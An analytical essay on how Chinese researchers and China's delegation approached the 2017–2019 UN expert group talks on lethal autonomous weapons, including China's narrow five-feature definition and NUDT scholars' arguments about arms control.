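# Chinese scholarship on the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2019

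## What was being negotiated in Geneva, and who in China wrote about it?

Diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for weapons that find, select and attack targets without human intervention. A Group of Governmental Experts met five times in Geneva from November 2017 to August 2019 to discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Most of the group's members were officials rather than engineers or scholars. China attended from the first session, and in April 2018 it backed a ban on using such weapons, which it defined narrowly, but not on developing or producing them. Over the same years a fairly small circle of Chinese researchers, many at a military university in Changsha, followed the talks and published their views.

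### A treaty built for one weapon at a time

The CCW exists to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its bans and restrictions are all in protocols attached to it, each on one kind of weapon. Evans (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings*, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A state can accept one protocol and not another, and can attach conditions. In 2009 the United States reserved the right to use incendiary weapons against military targets among civilians where it judged that other weapons would do more harm.

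The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers matters most here because China later named it as a model. It forbids the parties to use lasers designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. States agreed on it before such lasers had become a normal part of war, so it is the obvious precedent for outlawing a weapon before armies depend on it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched in 2013, cited it in February 2018 as a pre-emptive ban that had grown out of an earlier expert group. But the campaign wanted to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and the laser protocol does not prohibit development or production.

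Another difficulty with the comparison is that a blinding laser is a device, which a lawyer can describe by what its makers built it to do, while autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to selected functions of a missile, a gun or a submarine. The delegations ran into this problem in 2018, when they noted that autonomy is a spectrum and that a purely technical threshold would be hard to set.

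New protocols need consensus, and the mandate in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) also required the expert group to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus. Consensus means that no state objects, even if some are not in favour, so one objecting state can block a result.

In August 2018, several states opposed negotiating a treaty. Joshua Dorosin, a deputy legal adviser at the US State Department, told the group that it was "premature to enter into negotiations on a legally binding instrument", and also rejected talks on a political declaration or a code of conduct. Russia and a few others took a similar line. Klare (2018), in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*, concluded that the group had managed nothing beyond a recommendation to keep talking. That is right about a treaty but slightly harsh overall, since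 the delegations also affirmed ten "possible guiding principles", an early version of the list they settled in 2019.

The rule also affects how seriously to take a state's declared position. Any government that dislikes a ban can block it by withholding agreement, so a government can call for one with little risk of having to live under it, as long as it can rely on others to object.

### Five sessions and no mandate for a treaty

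Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, recounts that states discussed autonomous weapons at informal CCW meetings from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016 they formalised the talks by creating the expert group. Its first session was due in April 2017, but the organisers moved it to August and then cancelled it because states had not paid their dues. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, the campaign's own account, attributes most of the debt to Brazil, which had paid nothing since 2010. Brazil paid later that year, and delegates from 86 countries met from 13 to 17 November 2017. The group met again from 9 to 13 April and 27 to 31 August 2018, and then in March and August 2019.

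The UN expert group's task was to examine emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and to identify the rules and principles that apply to them. It had no authority to draft a treaty, and whether to grant that authority was one of the main disputes. In 2018 the delegations had four subjects on the agenda: what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, what part humans must keep in the use of lethal force, what military uses the technology might have, and how to respond to these issues.

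States fell into three camps over whether to ban autonomous weapons. By the end of the first session, 22 states wanted a ban, including Brazil, Iraq and Uganda, which had joined the call that week. Venezuela, speaking for the more than 100 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, pressed for new international law. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a ban. France and Germany took a middle position, calling a ban premature and proposing a political declaration followed by a code of conduct, neither legally binding. Belgium, Spain, Switzerland and the European Union supported their proposal.

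The opponents gave different reasons. American and British delegates said it was too early. Israel's delegation pointed to the "futuristic nature" of the weapons and to disagreement about how to define them. Others held that existing law already applied in full, so no new law was needed, and some military speakers expected autonomous systems to spare civilians by distinguishing targets better. Supporters of a ban answered that machines could not make the judgements the law requires, and they feared an arms race and the spread of the weapons to terrorists. By August 2018, according to Klare, nearly every delegation opposed deploying *fully* autonomous weapons. The remaining disagreement was largely about whether to make that position legally binding.

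Two accounts conflict on China's position in November 2017. Evans lists China with Algeria and Egypt among the supporters of a ban on development and use. Wareham lists it with Japan, Latvia, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which opposed any action at that stage. Wareham's account is more credible, because the campaign was counting supporters state by state and would have wanted to include China, and because when China did support a ban five months later, it left out development.

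### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Much of the argument was about the human's role in operating the weapon. A warship's gun for shooting down incoming missiles, for example, could work in three ways. With a human *in* the loop, the radar and computer find and track the missile, but the gun fires only when an operator orders it to. With a human *on* the loop, the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, the gun searches for, selects and fires at targets unsupervised, which is what people usually mean by a fully autonomous weapon.

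The same gun may be capable of all three, depending on a setting and the crew's orders, so an inspector could not tell them apart by looking at the gun. Supervision can also be limited in practice. If a missile will hit in a few seconds, the operator on the loop has time to do little except let the gun fire.

In its paper for the informal meeting of April 2016, titled *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016) in Chinese, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention, whether or not a person is watching. This definition includes some weapons already in service, which the ICRC considered an advantage because governments could test their legal and ethical views on real equipment. Some states preferred a narrower definition, limited to the systems that worried them most. A ban based on the ICRC's definition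 would cover some weapons that armed forces already own, while a sufficiently narrow definition would exempt almost all of them.

Whatever the definition, delegations agreed that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons. Three of its rules came up constantly:

- Distinction: an attacker must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
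- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the harm it can be expected to do to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage.
- Precaution: the attacker must take feasible steps to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

These rules are fairly easy to satisfy with the ship's gun, because a missile over open water looks like little else and there may be no civilians for miles. They are much harder to satisfy with a machine that hunts for fighters in a town. It would have to tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded and out of the battle, and weigh a military gain against the lives of civilians nearby. The United Nations' summary of the first session's legal discussion concluded that respecting the three rules requires some minimum of human control, including the ability to intervene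 after the weapon is activated. How much control is enough, and whether to call it "meaningful" or "appropriate", remained in dispute.

The law also provides for a check before any fighting, called a weapons review. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid using it in some or all circumstances. An obvious weakness is that each government judges its own weapons. Finland, Israel, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States thought national reviews were the best way to deal with LAWS. The ICRC's Kathleen Lawand called them crucial but not necessarily sufficient. China's delegation took much the same view, arguing that states also had to work on the problem together.

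### Who was writing in China

Chinese researchers had little visible part in the sessions. Nine outside experts addressed the group's panels in 2018, and one of them, Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, came from a Chinese institution. Specialists could also attend as members of a national delegation, so this count does not measure China's expertise in the room. Still, it means that Chinese scholarship on the talks is mostly in journals and think-tank papers, where it helps to know whom the authors work for.

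The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) answers directly to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The military reorganised the university in July 2017, four months before the expert group first met. NUDT's prospectus for doctoral applicants, *2026年博士研究生招生简章* (2025), describes research on advanced weapons as one of the university's important tasks and lists supercomputers and hypersonic propulsion among its achievements. By then, NUDT supervisors were offering doctoral topics in unmanned swarms and autonomous cooperative control. An NUDT scholar who writes about limits on autonomous weapons therefore works for an institution with a direct interest in the technology. Working there also gives the scholar access to engineers whom most international relations specialists never meet.

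Not all the authors were senior officers. *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons are changing future war"; Zhu and Long 2019) reviews a book by the American analyst Paul Scharre. Zhu Qichao directed NUDT's institute for national security and military strategy, while Long Kun was a master's student at the university and an intern at its think tank on defence science and technology. They were writing for civilians as well as soldiers, since the review appeared in *China International Strategy Review* alongside civilian work on foreign policy.

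The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing opened on 7 November 2018, according to its *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026). By then the expert group had held three sessions and China had already set out its position, so the centre could not have helped shape that position, though its individual members may have done so earlier. CISS belongs to a civilian university, but a deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee heads the centre's management committee. In a message published by CISS, its chairperson says that think tanks on international affairs mainly serve policy and should keep to "the political direction of serving the Party, the country and the people".

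Whatever foreign readers think of that purpose or the centre's politics, they can use the evidence in its research. For a later study of the expert group, CISS researchers conducted 21 interviews with members of different national delegations and sat in on six meetings. They found that delegates at the early talks argued repeatedly, with little progress, over words such as "autonomous", "automated" and "intelligent", and that the debate became more productive when it turned to human control.

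The China Institute of International Studies (CIIS), not to be confused with CISS, answers to the foreign ministry, whose diplomats speak for China in Geneva. It was founded in 1956. *International Relations Think Tanks*, a 2002 article in the *China Quarterly*, reports that Mao Zedong ordered its creation after advisers failed to foresee the upheavals in Poland and Hungary. Among other work, it makes policy recommendations on pressing issues, according to a profile by BRSN (2019), a network for research on China's Belt and Road programme. CIIS authors are therefore closer than NUDT authors to the officials who draft China's statements, though they are not among those officials.

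Some research was connected to the state through its funding or commissioning rather than through the author's employer. A paper that Long Kun and Xu Nengwu published in 2020 came out of a 2018 project of the Office for International Military Cooperation. This office belongs to the Central Military Commission and manages the armed forces' foreign relations. Sbragia and Allen (2022), in *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy*, identify an arms control and compliance office within it. The paper appeared in the journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which the Center for Global Development describes as a government-affiliated think tank that advises on decisions. The military therefore probably wanted research on the Geneva talks while they were under way, and Long and Xu probably wrote with official readers in mind. The project doesn't show whether those readers accepted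 the advice.

In the CCW, China's government states its position through its delegation's speeches and through working papers, which only states may submit. It submitted no working paper for the November 2017 session and submitted its first to the expert group in April 2018. A Chinese journal article is not a government statement, even when the armed forces employed its authors and sponsored the project. An author may be explaining official policy, recommending a change to it or trying out an argument that no official has adopted.

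## What did China propose in April 2018, and how narrow was its definition?

China set out its position in a paper of December 2016, another paper of 11 April 2018, and a statement by its delegation in Geneva on 13 April 2018. All three concern limits on lethal autonomous weapons, but they commit China to different things.

### From a protocol on use to a ban on use

In its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China called the definition and scope of LAWS the "precondition and basis" for discussing anything else. It doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, denied that they could make proportionate decisions, and expected difficulty holding anyone accountable for their use. China thought national weapons reviews would not solve these problems because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding. It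 therefore wanted a new, legally binding protocol on "issues related to the use of LAWS", and cited the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent.

That wording is not quite a call for a ban, because a protocol on issues related to use could restrict the weapons without prohibiting them. However, China's chosen model, the laser protocol, is a prohibition. China also dismissed "meaningful human control", the campaign's preferred standard, as too vague to define the human role.

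In its April 2018 paper (CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7), China set out the five-part definition and was more guarded about new law. According to Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, China did not repeat its support for a binding protocol in the paper. It asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms", and added that no "pre-set premises or prejudged outcome" should hold back the development of AI.

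On 13 April, the last day of the session, China's delegation went further than either paper. It announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added China to its list of states in favour of a ban and asked the delegation what the ban would cover. The list grew from 22 to 26 states that week. The campaign told the meeting, in a statement published by Human Rights Watch, that China had confirmed its call was "limited to use only". Wareham later explained that China did not support banning development or production.

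Wareham also describes the April statement as the first time China had expressed a wish to negotiate a prohibition. That is fair if it refers only to the word "prohibition", but China had backed a binding protocol on use sixteen months earlier. The April statement seems to return to that 2016 position in firmer language, after a paper that had left it out.

Under a use-only ban, a state may design, test, build and store the weapon. China's version stays close to the laser protocol, though "use only" appears to leave out that protocol's ban on transfers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 shows the weakness of this approach. It prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but not their production, and several powers built large stocks before a 1993 convention also outlawed possession. A use-only ban on autonomous weapons would be even harder to enforce, because an army could lawfully use the same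 drone every day under supervision and break the ban by changing a setting. The proposal also would not have stopped the Chinese air force's competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania notes that the air force released details of the competition on the day the delegation spoke.

### The five features

The April 2018 paper characterised LAWS as follows, in the English text that Kania and Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, quote:

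- Lethality: the weapon has a "sufficient payload (charge)" and lethal means.
- Autonomy: humans neither intervene nor exercise control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination: "once started there is no way to terminate the device".
- Indiscriminate effect: the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios, and targets".
- Evolution: by interacting with its environment the device learns autonomously and expands its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations".

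Lawyers and philosophers have trouble with lethality, the first item on China's list. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that whether a thing is lethal generally depends on how people use it, so even a household hammer can be lethal. China's wording avoids some of this difficulty by applying the test to the payload. But blinding lasers, which China cites as its precedent, do not kill, so they would not meet the criterion.

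In 2016 China presented the inability to distinguish civilians as a likely fault of autonomous weapons and a reason to regulate them. In 2018 it made this fault, which it called indiscriminate effect, part of the definition of LAWS, so a machine that distinguishes civilians well enough, or whose owner says it does, is not a LAWS. An investigation or weapons review ought to determine whether a weapon can make that distinction, but under this definition the question has to be settled before the rules apply.

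China's definition appears to cover only weapons with all five features. The passage that Bode and colleagues quote is not explicit on this, though they call the features "essential". But if any one feature were enough, every rifle would count as an autonomous weapon because it is lethal, and nothing in the list marks some items as optional. China removed most of the doubt in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which repeats the list almost word for word and proposes considering a prohibition on systems "with all of the five characteristics".

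### Three weapons against the list

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The table compares a loitering munition that picks its own target, but whose attack an operator can call off by radio, with two other weapons. One is the ship's gun from the previous section, set to fire at incoming missiles without an order, and the other is an ordinary anti-personnel landmine. The comparison is based on the assumption that none of the three has software that changes after launch or activation.

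| Feature | Loitering munition with abort link | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Landmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No | No | Arguably |
| Indiscriminate effect | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution | No | No | No |

The operator's ability to abort the attack is enough to put the loitering munition outside China's definition, even if the munition counts as autonomous in China's sense. That depends on whether an unused power to intervene counts as control. If the enemy jammed the abort link, the operator could no longer stop the attack, but the munition would still fall outside the definition. It looks for the outline of a tank or the signal of a radar, so it does not attack regardless of target, and it does not learn during its flight.

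The gun falls outside China's definition because its crew can switch it off. The definition covers only weapons that have no means of termination, so a switch that nobody could realistically reach in time would apparently still exclude a weapon. The gun also fires only at objects that fit its criteria, such as a certain speed and heading.

The landmine comes much closer to meeting the definition. Nobody decides when it explodes, it explodes no matter who steps on it, and the unit that laid it cannot disarm it from a distance, though a deminer can dig it up. It lacks evolution, since a pressure plate does not learn. Leaving mines out is reasonable in itself, because the CCW already has a protocol on them, but the comparison shows how odd the combination of features is. Two of them describe a crude weapon that nobody can stop and that hits anyone, while another describes a very advanced weapon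 that learns new skills on its own.

A weapon with all five characteristics would be something like an armed robot that accepts no commands once released, changes its own behaviour as it fights, and kills people indiscriminately. Few commanders would want one near their own troops. Using it would also break the rule of distinction, which already binds armies, so a treaty limited to such weapons would clearly label them and perhaps stigmatise them, but would add little new law.

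### Is the definition too narrow?

Kania criticised the definition within days of the session. Under it, a system would not technically be a LAWS if it had even limited human involvement, could tell lawful from unlawful targets, or had a failsafe for shutting it down after a malfunction. Kania argued that banning only the remaining systems could be symbolic, and could implicitly legitimise highly or even fully autonomous weapons that lack one of the other qualities in the definition. Bode and colleagues credit the definition with conceptual clarity but reach a similar conclusion. They write that other states in favour of a ban start from autonomy and human control, whereas China sets an extremely high threshold.

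Kania also compares the definition with a 2011 entry in the Chinese military's dictionary of military terminology, which defines an artificial intelligence weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The ability to distinguish targets is central to that entry, but the diplomats' definition excludes weapons that have it. The entry is good evidence that the armed forces had a name for the large class of weapons that the Geneva definition leaves out. It is weaker evidence of bad faith, because a dictionary entry is supposed to cover a whole field, while a treaty definition specifies what to forbid. Kania herself also warns that military thinking had moved on since 2011.

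Chinese delegates interviewed by Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* did not regard the definition as narrow. They thought that fast technical progress could soon produce weapons with zero human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. A forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, reproduces the passage.

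This was a reasonable forecast, but it answers only part of the criticism. Removing human oversight would satisfy the autonomy feature and perhaps the one on termination, but it would not make a weapon indiscriminate or able to evolve. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. Bode and colleagues stress how hard this is to verify, and the manufacturer says that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. Even if the panel was entirely right, a Kargu-2 that chose its targets by some criterion would fall outside China's definition, so the future that the delegates described could arrive without any weapons covered by their proposed ban.

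States other than China made a better practical argument for a restrictive definition. In April 2018, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, Greece wanted to leave out defensive weapons such as missile interceptors, and Russia wanted to exclude existing highly automated weapons. Navies will not give up a gun that protects their crews by reacting faster than people can. The United States went further and presented its Phalanx and Aegis air defence systems as models of how humans and machines should work together. Because the group needs consensus, a definition that includes these systems would probably prevent a treaty.

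This is a sound reason for rejecting the broad definition that the Red Cross favoured, but it doesn't justify one as narrow as China's. Negotiators could exempt weapons that fire only at incoming missiles and still cover a drone that hunts people, which is roughly what Greece's approach would allow. In 2016, China had asked for distinctions between offensive and defensive uses, and between lethal and non-lethal ones. The five features don't distinguish offence from defence, and they exempt both the ship's gun and the hunting drone.

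In November 2017, the Chinese delegation observed that participants were discussing different things, some unicorns and others zebras and donkeys (Pytlak, 2018, *Still in pursuit of the unizonk*). China's own paper, in April 2018, defined autonomous weapons narrowly enough to cover only the unicorns, weapons that did not yet exist. Researchers at NUDT then took up the definition in their articles.

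### Why support a ban at all?

Outside researchers have had to infer China's reasons. Kania suspects they were tactical. The Chinese military's concept of "legal warfare" treats international law as a way to constrain an adversary and deny it legitimacy. On this reading, a vague commitment to a ban leaves China free to develop the weapons while putting pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the issue. Kania raises this as a possibility, and the evidence supports little more than that.

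Bode and colleagues see fear of a technologically superior opponent as the main motive. Chinese documents warn that advanced states could use such weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony", and many Chinese analysts have seen the United States as the leader in this field since the Gulf War of 1991 and its later drone campaigns. *The US factor in Chinese perceptions of militarized AI*, a policy paper based on Chinese-language scholarship, also finds that American success in AI has become a primary source of anxiety among Chinese strategists. The anxiety seems real, but if the aim was to hold American weapons back, the five features were poorly suited to it, because they would not cover Phalanx, Aegis or almost anything else in the American arsenal. The explanation works only if Chinese officials were worried about machines that did not exist yet, which is what delegates told Qiao-Franco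 and Bode in interviews.

Qiao-Franco and Bode trace China's ambivalence to competing practices in diplomacy, defence, the economy, and science and technology, each of which pushes the country's position in a different direction. Their account does not require an overall plan, and it would explain how one delegation could submit a paper warning against obstacles to AI and call for a ban in the same week. It is hard to test, though, because a deliberately ambiguous policy would produce much the same evidence.

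The Communist Party also has reasons to dislike weapons that nobody can stop. Kania writes that Chinese command culture values centralised control and that the military hesitates to give even human subordinates much freedom. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, identify "Party-led human control" as a defining principle of Chinese debate on the subject, alongside a strategic use of ambiguity. China may therefore sincerely object to the weapons it proposed to ban. But it would give up little by banning them, since it would hardly want them anyway, and the 2018 texts do not show whether principle or convenience came first.

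China's later conduct makes it unlikely that a ban was ever a high priority, whatever its reason for proposing one. Bode and colleagues, who attended sessions of the expert group, saw no clear urgency about a binding treaty in the Chinese delegation, and found no public Chinese law against developing autonomous weapons. China meanwhile continued to build armed drones and loitering munitions, including the CH-901 and WS-43, which can reportedly fly autonomously and locate targets.

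### What became of the definition

In December 2021 China submitted a paper on military AI in general to the CCW's review conference. Xinhua (2021), the state news agency, quoted the disarmament ambassador Li Song as calling it the first of its kind under the convention, with proposals on research and development as well as deployment and use. Bode and colleagues read a foreign ministry document from the same year as supporting an agreement not to *develop* fully autonomous weapons that humans cannot suspend at any time. If they are right, China's stated position had moved beyond that of 2018, which covered only use.

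The 2022 working paper used the five features, which had previously defined LAWS, to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states should prohibit. Each country would regulate "acceptable" ones according to its own situation. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution.

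This was an improvement, because China now set requirements for weapons that its 2018 definition had ignored. Some weapons still fit neither category, however. A munition that picks its targets carefully but cannot be recalled falls outside the unacceptable category because it lacks some of the five features, and outside the acceptable category because nobody can suspend it. China left such cases open, and described its list as "not limited to" the five features. Because a weapon must have every listed feature to be prohibited, any addition would narrow the ban further. The paper also invites more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, the two features an inspector would find hardest to measure.

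The paper is less clear about development than the delegation had been in 2018. China wrote of a legal instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", without the words "use only", and asked countries for more self-restraint in research. Yet it again named the laser protocol, which leaves development lawful, as the example to follow. It also insisted that straying from lethality in the discussions would be contrary to the goal of the CCW. That claim is awkward because the protocol China takes as its model bans blinding, which is not lethal.

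China kept the cumulative test unchanged in its contributions to the expert group through 2025, according to Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an analysis for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy. Mako describes China's position as one of "meaningful human control", which is misleading because China rejected that phrase in 2016 and used only the term "human control" in its 2022 paper.

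China has since attached conditions to its willingness to negotiate. In October 2025 it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and that states should first agree on working characterisations and the scope of regulation (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*). In a 2016 paper, China had called definitions a precondition for discussion, but it had also backed a protocol without saying that the protocol should wait. On 6 November 2025 the committee adopted a resolution urging progress towards an instrument, with 156 states in favour. Mako reports that the United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained.

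China's *Working paper* (2025), which it submitted to the CCW later that month, praises the convention as the most appropriate forum and stresses consensus. It mentions neither the five features nor a ban.

The CCW's review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as Russia and the United States. The decision leaves the instrument's content and legal force open, so states still lack the agreement on scope that China wants before any negotiation.

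## What did researchers at the National University of Defense Technology argue?

NUDT researchers began publishing on the Geneva talks in 2018. Like the diplomats, they were interested in definitions, but they wrote more openly about whether the major powers would ever accept limits on weapons that might win wars, and what China should do if those powers refused.

### Moral pressure and military advantage

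In April 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) told the expert group that states could conclude a binding protocol by the end of 2019. Liu Yangyue, an associate professor at NUDT's School of Arts and Sciences, thought the prospects were poor. In *Autonomous Weapons in the Context of Global Security Governance* (2018), Liu attributed the push for control mainly to moral objections, above all the objection to machines killing on their own. The process had moved faster than in other areas of arms control, but Liu doubted that moral concern would be enough to win the major powers' support.

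Part of the problem was that nobody had clearly defined which weapons the controls would cover. Liu also argues that the security case for singling out autonomous weapons is weak, because other emerging technologies carry similar risks, while states still have strong strategic incentives to develop and use these weapons. Liu therefore recommends "soft law", meaning norms that states accept without a legal obligation, and thinks China could do more to shape these norms while protecting its strategic interests. This is closer to the political declaration that France and Germany wanted than to the binding protocol that China's delegation had called for.

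Liu was right about the CCW, where states had no protocol by the end of 2019 and still could not agree to negotiate one in November 2026. The argument is less convincing as a general rule about moral campaigns. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines grew out of a humanitarian campaign, and most states joined it, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Its supporters negotiated it outside the CCW, so they did not need every state's consent. But mines were cheap weapons that many small armies used, so the ban changed a lot even without the major powers. A ban on advanced autonomous weapons would achieve less, at least at first, without the countries most able to build them.

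### Lowering the threshold of war

Xu Nengwu and Ge Hongchang, also at NUDT, took a more alarmed view in an article in the Chinese journal *Contemporary International Relations* (2018, issue 7). Lyle Goldstein, a research professor at the US Naval War College, described the article to American readers in *China's Olive Branch to Save the World from AI Weapons* (The National Interest, 2019).

Xu and Ge begin with Xi Jinping's call to build up China's manufacturing and AI, then argue for limits on where that work leads. They describe an arms race already under way at sea, on land, in the air and in space, and call it a Pandora's box. Their examples include the X-47B, an American drone that takes off from aircraft carriers, and an unmanned armoured vehicle that Russia sent to Syria.

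Xu and Ge's main strategic worry is that AI weapons "significantly" lower the threshold of war. The usual reasoning is that a government that sends machines risks fewer of its own soldiers and so meets less resistance at home. Xu and Ge also expect machines without emotion or ethical reasoning to cause massacres, and object that targeted killings by drones violate a person's right to a fair trial. The fair-trial objection has little to do with autonomy, because a human crew normally chooses the target of a drone strike, and the person killed has had no trial whether a human or a machine makes the choice.

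Xu and Ge proposed a framework negotiated through the UN and based on transparency and the rule of law. As a first step, a small group of specialists in robotics, computer science, law, ethics and defence would draw up an agenda. Such a panel could have settled technical questions faster than the officials in Geneva, though any treaty would still have gone back to the governments those officials represented. Xu and Ge also wanted the UN to keep a "hegemonic country" from writing the rules alone, and thought that China, as a permanent member of the Security Council, should take an active part.

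Goldstein welcomed the article but warned that it was scholarship, not an official proposal, and "maybe just a trial balloon", meaning an idea that officials let someone else publish so they can watch the reaction. It may have been one, but Goldstein gives no evidence, and Chinese officials hardly needed to test the idea of UN talks, since their delegation had publicly called for a protocol in April. Goldstein also expected American conservatives to call the article a Trojan horse meant to make the United States complacent, and thought this excessively paranoid.

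Xu and Ge worked at NUDT. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) names the university among the authoritative military institutions that expect AI weapons to become increasingly important, even decisive. Xu and Ge could evidently argue in public for restraint while their university expected to need the weapons.

### Ideas from an American book

Much of the framework that NUDT researchers later used came from *Army of None*, a 2018 book by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted American policy on autonomy in weapons. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun translated the book into Chinese with Wang Shu, and Zhu and Long's 2019 review discusses its arguments in detail.

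Several of them complicate Xu and Ge's case. Some scholars say that drone swarms favour the attacker and so make war more likely. Scharre replies that the defender can have swarms too. His reply addresses the point about attack and defence, but not the political one, since a government with swarms can still fight while losing fewer of its own soldiers.

Scharre is also unsure whether fully autonomous weapons would make a crisis more dangerous. A weapon that needs no radio link gives the enemy less reason to begin a war by striking satellites. Leaders might also be more cautious if they could not predict what the machines would do, which Scharre calls the "mad robot theory". But a weapon out of contact cannot receive an order to stop. Scharre compares this with the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed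 a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them. Zhu and Long treat the overall effect on stability as an open question.

They are firmer about the law, arguing that giving machines complete power over life and death would free war from legal restraint, because the law of war binds people, not machines. Most of their criticism of Scharre is political. They object to the term "rogue states", to the Japanese name for the Diaoyu Islands, which China and Japan both claim, and to Scharre's remarks about Chinese surveillance. They also complain that Scharre only sketches the four options for arms control: banning fully autonomous weapons, banning autonomous weapons that target people, writing a code of conduct, and adopting a general principle that preserves human judgement in war.

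Xu and Long surveyed the Geneva debate in the *Journal of International Security Studies* (2019), sorting the points of agreement and dispute into technical, ethical, legal and military ones. This division is useful because answering one kind of objection often leaves the others unresolved. For example, a machine that could tell soldiers from civilians better than any human would meet much of the legal objection. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Scharre discusses, would still object that killing someone without human deliberation violates human dignity. Scharre doubts this argument because deaths from machine guns and bombs are not dignified either. The military danger might even grow, because armies would trust such machines more and use more of them.

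Zhu and Long wrote that states by then broadly agreed that some human intervention had to remain. They nevertheless thought the outlook for arms control was poor, because non-governmental organisations were leading the effort and no major military power was among the states involved, whereas such powers had led most successful bans. The claim about major powers is odd in a Chinese review from 2019, because China had joined the campaign's list of supporters a year earlier. Zhu and Long may have been summarising Scharre's book, which came out within days of China's announcement, or they may not have considered support for a narrow ban on use to be leadership.

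### Five obstacles to a treaty

Long and Xu set out a fuller programme in their 2020 paper, which came from a project of the military's foreign relations office. They identify five obstacles to controlling autonomous weapons: definition, political will, military temptation, accountability and verification.

Because states dispute the definition of autonomous weapons, they cannot agree on what they would be giving up. The governments most able to build the weapons have the least political will, as Liu also argued.

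Zhu and Long take from Scharre three advantages that explain why autonomous weapons tempt militaries. They save labour, whereas a single Predator drone needs dozens of people to fly it and analyse its data. They react much faster than humans, which matters when many missiles arrive at once. And they can keep fighting when the enemy has jammed communications. This last advantage is the biggest problem for arms control, because a person can control a distant weapon only through a link that the enemy will try to cut, so the weapon is most valuable when nobody can supervise it.

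Accountability is difficult because a machine cannot stand trial. If it kills civilians by mistake, the commander may have given a lawful order and the programmer may have had no way to foresee the error. The victims' families then have nobody to hold responsible. In their review, Zhu and Long add that soldiers might kill more casually if none of them had to answer for it. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would remove only the extreme cases. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, notes that responsibility is also hard to assign when a machine does much of the work and a human is only partly involved.

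Verification is probably the hardest of the five, because it would remain a problem even among governments that sincerely wanted a treaty. Inspectors can count missile silos, but autonomy is mostly software, which anyone can copy at no cost and send across a border in moments. Scharre points out that even high-school students can build robots. Few armies would let inspectors read the code in their drones, and one that did could load a different version after the inspectors left. National weapons reviews don't help much either, because China and other major powers reveal very little about them, according to Mako.

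### A selective ban

To get around these obstacles, Long and Xu propose a selective ban, limited to weapons beyond all human control. States would add it to the CCW as a new protocol. Long and Xu would also treat weapons aimed at people more strictly than other weapons, and would begin with autonomous nuclear weapons.

A selective ban requires the major powers to give up fewer weapons, which should ease the problems of political will and military temptation, but it does little to make verification easier.

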